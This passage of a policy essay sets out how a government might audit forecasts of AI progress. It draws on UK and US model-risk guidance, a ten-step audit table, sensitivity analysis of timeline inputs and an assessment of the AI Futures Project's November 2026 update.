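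These rules mainly cover analysis that a department produces or pays for, so no official is clearly responsible for checking a predicted date that a minister reads on the AI Futures Project's website. The closest rule covers reusing existing work, and it may require a check that the original method and assumptions suit the new purpose.

US bank regulators issued their first full guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on April 17. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, centers on "effective challenge", which means that reviewers need the expertise to understand a model, enough independence to criticize it and enough standing to get it changed. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or simple spreadsheet arithmetic. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance.

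Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when an input changes. In 2013 Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed a broader check, "sensitivity auditing", which also covers who built the model, for what purpose, and which questions its framing leaves out. Their 2020 manifesto in *Nature*, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, warns that each feature added for realism also adds uncertain inputs, so a more detailed model can be less accurate. This concern is reasonable for a model with 33 parameters.

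There is little evidence on how far such rules reduce errors, and neither the UK handbook nor the US guidance includes any measurements. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) found that UK departments had improved since 2013 but still often neglected uncertainty. JPMorgan's spreadsheet error came to light a year after SR 11-7. In 2023 England's Department for Education announced school funding that would have cost about £370 million more than it had budgeted, because its checks had missed a mistake in its pupil numbers. We can't conclude from such cases that the rules don't work, because nobody counts the errors that checks prevent. But an audit probably misses many errors, as spreadsheet inspections do.

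### An audit in ten steps

Here is one way to combine these rules into an audit of an AI forecast.

| Step | What it catches | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision and the value at which it changes | Effort spent on precision that nobody needs | Officials can't say what they would do if the date were five years later |
| 2. Fix the milestone and who will judge it reached | Forecasts that nobody can score | Two readers could disagree about whether it has happened |
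| 3. List each input as measured, fitted or judged | Opinions that look like data | An input has no source, or its source is another forecast |
| 4. Have outsiders rebuild the model | Coding errors and undocumented choices | The rebuild gives another date and nobody can explain why |
| 5. Test all the inputs together | Inputs that matter mostly in combination | The range of dates is much wider than single tests suggested |
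| 6. Run the model on earlier data | Equations that don't describe AI progress | The model would have missed what happened next |
| 7. Keep a public log of revisions | Dates or definitions that change unnoticed | Nobody can find last year's forecast |
| 8. Report the model's output apart from the authors' final judgment | Intuition that looks like calculation | Readers see one date and can't tell where it came from |
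| 9. Round to what the evidence supports | False precision | The forecast names a month but its range covers decades |
| 10. State what evidence was withheld | Conclusions that outsiders can't check | The main argument depends on private data |

The audit should start with the decision the forecast is meant to inform, because this step can make the rest unnecessary. If the model's estimate and those of its harshest critics all fall on the same side of the threshold for acting, the ministry doesn't need to know which is right.

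The milestone in a forecast needs to be defined more carefully than it usually is. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may have in mind when they discuss AI timelines, including the development of an AI with certain abilities, the point after which people can no longer change course, and everyone's death. A ministry should write down which event it means and name in advance who will judge whether it has happened, preferably someone other than the forecaster or an AI company.

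Outsiders who rebuild the model should work from the written description instead of the code, or they may copy the code's mistakes. Few people build AI timeline models and most of them know each other, so it is hard to find reviewers with both the expertise and the independence that the US guidance calls for. When Thomas Kwa rebuilt the AI Futures Model, he asked Lifland to explain some of the modeling choices, which made the rebuild better informed but less independent. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, banks should also consider whether several models share the same assumptions or data.

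### How good is each input?

Calling an input "measured" doesn't mean that it is reliable. In 1990 Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation called NUSAP for describing the quality of a number. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree, where the pedigree describes how people arrived at the number. An auditor might describe Kokotajlo's August estimate of coding uplift like this:

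| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 2 |
| Unit | Speed of programmers at leading AI companies, as a multiple of their speed without AI |
| Spread | About 1.04 to 4 |
| Assessment | Low confidence, since the lowest figures are probably too low and the highest too high |
| Pedigree | One person's compromise between an experiment, a staff survey and a colleague's private estimate |

The METR (2026) experiment shows why pedigree matters. It broke down because developers avoided working without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't properly measure time for people who ran several AI agents at once.

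A survey may also measure a different quantity from the one a forecast needs, which the "unit" entry can reveal. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. In Kokotajlo's simple formula, with a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20, a present uplift of 3 puts the automated coder 16 months away, while an uplift of 1.4 puts it 28 months away. A modeler who used one figure when the formula needed the other would be wrong by a year, even with correct arithmetic.

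The doubling time involved just as much judgment. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's staff surveys implied that uplift minus 1 was doubling about every 2 months. The forecasters raised this to about 3.5 months because one model in the comparison was unusually good for its time. Kokotajlo then used 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt growth was slower. With an uplift of 2 today, those three figures put the automated coder 8, 15 and 21 months away. The adjustments may well be right, but an auditor should list the result as judged, even though it started from a survey.

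### Which input moves the date most?

Modelers often test inputs one at a time. In the earlier extrapolation example, AI needs 38 months to go from a 3-hour time horizon to one work-year. Raising the doubling time from 4 months to 5.5 adds 14 months, requiring three work-years instead of one adds 6, and making each doubling 10% longer than the last adds 20. Making all three changes at once gives a total of 101 months, rather than the 78 found by adding their separate effects to the original 38, because a longer initial doubling time makes every later doubling longer too.

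Variance-based sensitivity analysis avoids this problem by varying all the inputs together and calculating how much of the spread in dates is due to each. The share due to one input is:

S = Var(E[T | X]) / Var(T)

T is the time until the milestone and X is the input. E[T | X] is the average time when X is fixed and the other inputs vary. Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the average time changes a lot as X changes, X accounts for a large share of the spread in T.

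Suppose a modeler thinks doubling times of 4 and 5.5 months are equally likely, and so are required horizons of one work-month, one work-year and three work-years. The modeler takes probabilities for the shape of the curve from Lifland's in *AI 2027*: 45% that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, 45% that doublings stay the same length and 10% that each is 10% longer. Over all 18 combinations, the average time is 37.5 months and the variance is 263 (a standard deviation of about 16 months).

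| Input | Average time for each value | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the curve | 28, 41 or 64 months | 44% |
| Required horizon | 25, 40 or 47 months | 31% |
| Doubling time | 32 or 43 months | 13% |
| Combinations of inputs | | 12% |

The averages for the three curve shapes have a variance of 115, which is 44% of the forecast's total variance of 263. Nearly 60% of the 115 comes from the 10% chance that doublings get longer, so leaving out this unlikely case would make the forecast look much more certain.

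Only the doubling time in this table is fitted to data, and it matters least. Even a perfect measurement by METR would remove only about 13% of the variance on average. A government that wanted a better forecast would learn more from research into whether longer tasks get easier for AI and what replacing a programmer requires.

The ranking also depends on the ranges the modeler chose. If the longest possible requirement is 1,000 work-years instead of three, the curve and the required horizon each account for 32% of the variance, the doubling time for 3%, and combinations of inputs for 34%. An auditor should therefore ask who set the ranges and try wider ones. The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent, which would be wrong if, for example, people who think doublings get shorter also tend to think an automated coder needs a very long horizon.

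Kwa did something similar in METR's published sensitivity analysis of the simpler model, plotting the median date against each input while drawing the other inputs at random.

### Testing on old data and new

An auditor can test a model by hiding the most recent results and checking how well the model predicts them from earlier data. Epoch AI compared several curves this way in its study of whether AI progress had sped up. For three of its four measures, including METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, two straight lines with a break between them predicted the hidden results best. This suggests that the time horizons had switched to doubling at a faster but steady pace, which is some evidence against the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. But the test could cover only the range of tasks that METR had measured.

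Kwa doubts that old data can help audit the part of a model that describes AI automating research. For that part, an auditor can instead ask for predictions about the next few months. In METR's survey, for example, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. If the excess over 1 keeps growing by the same factor as in the first year, the 2027 figure will be 4.3. Asking the same question again in March 2027 would show whether this exponential formula or the respondents' own judgment came closer, although people may misjudge their own productivity in both years.

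### Auditing the November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project's November forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 is a good test for the ten steps. The team warned that the modeling might contain errors but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

| Step | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Partly passes | The post calls for a pause if the milestone is coming in 2027, but a government has to decide how probable that must be |
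| 2. Milestone | Partly passes | There is a definition, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team |
| 3. Inputs | Passes | Readers can trace the 1.7-fold speed-up to METR's estimate and to its guess about AI's share |
| 4. Rebuild | Partly passes | Tom Davidson's small model also gives 2027, but Kwa's rebuild is older and leaves out research taste |
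| 5. Joint test | Partly passes | The simulation varies its inputs together, but its February 2027 date assumes a speed-up of 1.7 |
| 6. Earlier data | Fails | The August model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up |
| 7. Log | Passes | The team's earlier forecasts are public and dated |
| 8. Output and judgment | Passes | The results of each method appear apart from the authors' own forecasts |
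| 9. Rounding | Partly passes | The final forecasts name a year or a broad range, but the title sounds much more certain |
| 10. Withheld evidence | Can't be judged from outside | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The update does best on openness and worst on testing. A result with less than a 4% chance can happen even if the model is right, but if a rival model had given it a 40% chance, the evidence would favor the rival by at least ten to one. The team then selected the runs that matched the new figure, so the match can't count as a success. The filtered model needs a fresh test, so an auditor should ask the team which speed-ups it would rule out for, say, May 2027.

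The milestone for the second forecast is also unclear. Lifland and colleagues first describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, and later as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. An AI could automate most office work by being as good as the average employee and much cheaper, so a labor ministry might face mass unemployment well before the AI met the second description. An audit should use the fuller definition that the post links to.

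The team's precision has improved since August. In August, Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, but his 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so the month meant very little. In November, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All* gave a 35–65% chance that the more advanced AI would arrive before 2028. That range is easier to defend, but many readers will remember only the title.

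Officials can check some of the withheld evidence indirectly. Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. This makes METR's figure less surprising, but both figures depend on Anthropic's data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller for messier work. An official who can see the unredacted report should read it before treating METR's figure of 1.7 as settled.

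Given these results, a government could reasonably use the update to speed up the creation of a testing agency, since the agency would be useful even if the date were wrong by several years. The government would need more evidence before making the date its main reason for a pause.

### The same audit for informal advice

If a government audits only models, it gives officials a reason to replace a model's figures with their own, as the committee in the West Coast case did. An adviser has no code to rebuild, but a ministry can ask for a dated written record of the forecast, the reasons for it, what would change the adviser's mind, any interests that might affect the forecast, and the adviser's past forecasts, including the wrong ones.

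In his November 18 post, Mowshowitz responds to the same evidence as the AI Futures Project's update, but mostly in words rather than numbers. He thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was less than 50% likely, "but not so far under 50%". The post is dated, gives reasons, and offers some idea of what would change his mind. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed AI down and nothing close to such an AI existed by the end of 2028, so an auditor could reasonably ask him again then.

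Checking Mowshowitz's past predictions takes more work. He says that METR's finding didn't surprise him, so an auditor should look for a post from before November in which he predicted something like it. He also writes that past predictive failures "are not what is important". That may be good advice for someone choosing a plan, but a ministry choosing advisers should still consider those failures.

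The comparison also shows how words can exaggerate a disagreement. Lifland and colleagues call the milestone likely in 2027 and Mowshowitz doesn't, so a minister might take their views as a yes and a no. If they meant 55% and 45%, the gap would matter only for a decision whose threshold lay between those figures. Mowshowitz's most useful advice doesn't depend on the exact probability. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when AI takes longer.

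Interests can affect both kinds of forecast. An employee of an AI company may own shares in it, an evaluator may depend on the company for access, and a forecaster who campaigns for a pause may find early dates easier to believe. These interests don't make a forecast wrong, but a minister should know about them. Advisers may become less frank if they expect to see their words in a newspaper, so a ministry can keep the record confidential for some years, as long as nobody can edit it once it is written.

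### Are audits worth the trouble?

A standing government team could keep up with new forecasts by auditing the AI Futures Model once and then checking only what changed. A full audit of each new forecast would often finish after the next one had appeared, since the AI Futures Project replaced its August forecast in less than three months and METR took 11 weeks to study one company. Under the Government Analysis Function rules, checks on repeat runs of a model should concentrate on which version is in use and on the new data and inputs. A rebuild probably needn't take long either, since Kwa's took 15 hours.

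Auditors can also tick boxes without finding mistakes. The UK government's *Quality assurance maturity model* lets departments assess their own checks, and they may rate themselves too generously. One UK department trains its reviewers on a model with deliberate errors, and a government could also plant errors to measure how well its audits work. Suppose an official plants 10 errors in a copy of a model, and the auditors find 6 of them along with 9 real ones. If real errors are about as hard to find as planted ones, the model contained about 15 real errors, and about 6 are still undiscovered. This method works for coding mistakes but not for bad assumptions, because an official can't plant a wrong assumption without knowing the right one.

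The hardest objection to answer is that an audit can give a weak model more authority than it deserves. A simulation of takeoff might have clean code and clear documentation even though its most important inputs are guesses, and a minister who hears that it "passed" may trust those guesses more. An auditor can reduce this risk by giving a verdict on each step instead of one overall grade, and by listing the decisions that the forecast is good enough for. The US guidance similarly warns that even a sound model is risky if people use it for the wrong purpose. But readers of the UN climate panel's reports mostly ignored a table of definitions, and some ministers will ignore a table of verdicts too. If the audit finds that a takeoff date is based only on one person's guesses, the auditor should recommend that the minister's briefing describe the guesses and leave out the date.

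### A short audit for urgent decisions

Both sets of official rules allow for emergencies. A bank can use an unvalidated model if it tells users about the model's limits and restricts or closely monitors its use. UK analysts can skip some steps, but someone other than the analyst must still check the work. The following version is a proposed procedure. Two people who had no part in the forecast should be able to complete it in a day or two.

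1. Write down the options and the probability or date at which the choice between them changes. Stop if every credible forecast falls on the same side.
2. Ask the forecasters which three inputs move the date most and who chose them. Run the model with all three set high and all three set low.
3. Find the group's previous forecast and compare it with what has happened since.
4. Put the same question to an informal adviser who hasn't seen the model's date, and record the answer and the reasons.
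5. Give the minister a rounded range, the main piece of evidence that nobody outside could check, and a date after which the forecast expires.

Until a full audit is complete, the government should use the forecast only for actions it can easily reverse, unless waiting would do more harm than a mistake. The adviser in the fourth step must answer before seeing the model's date, to avoid anchoring on it.
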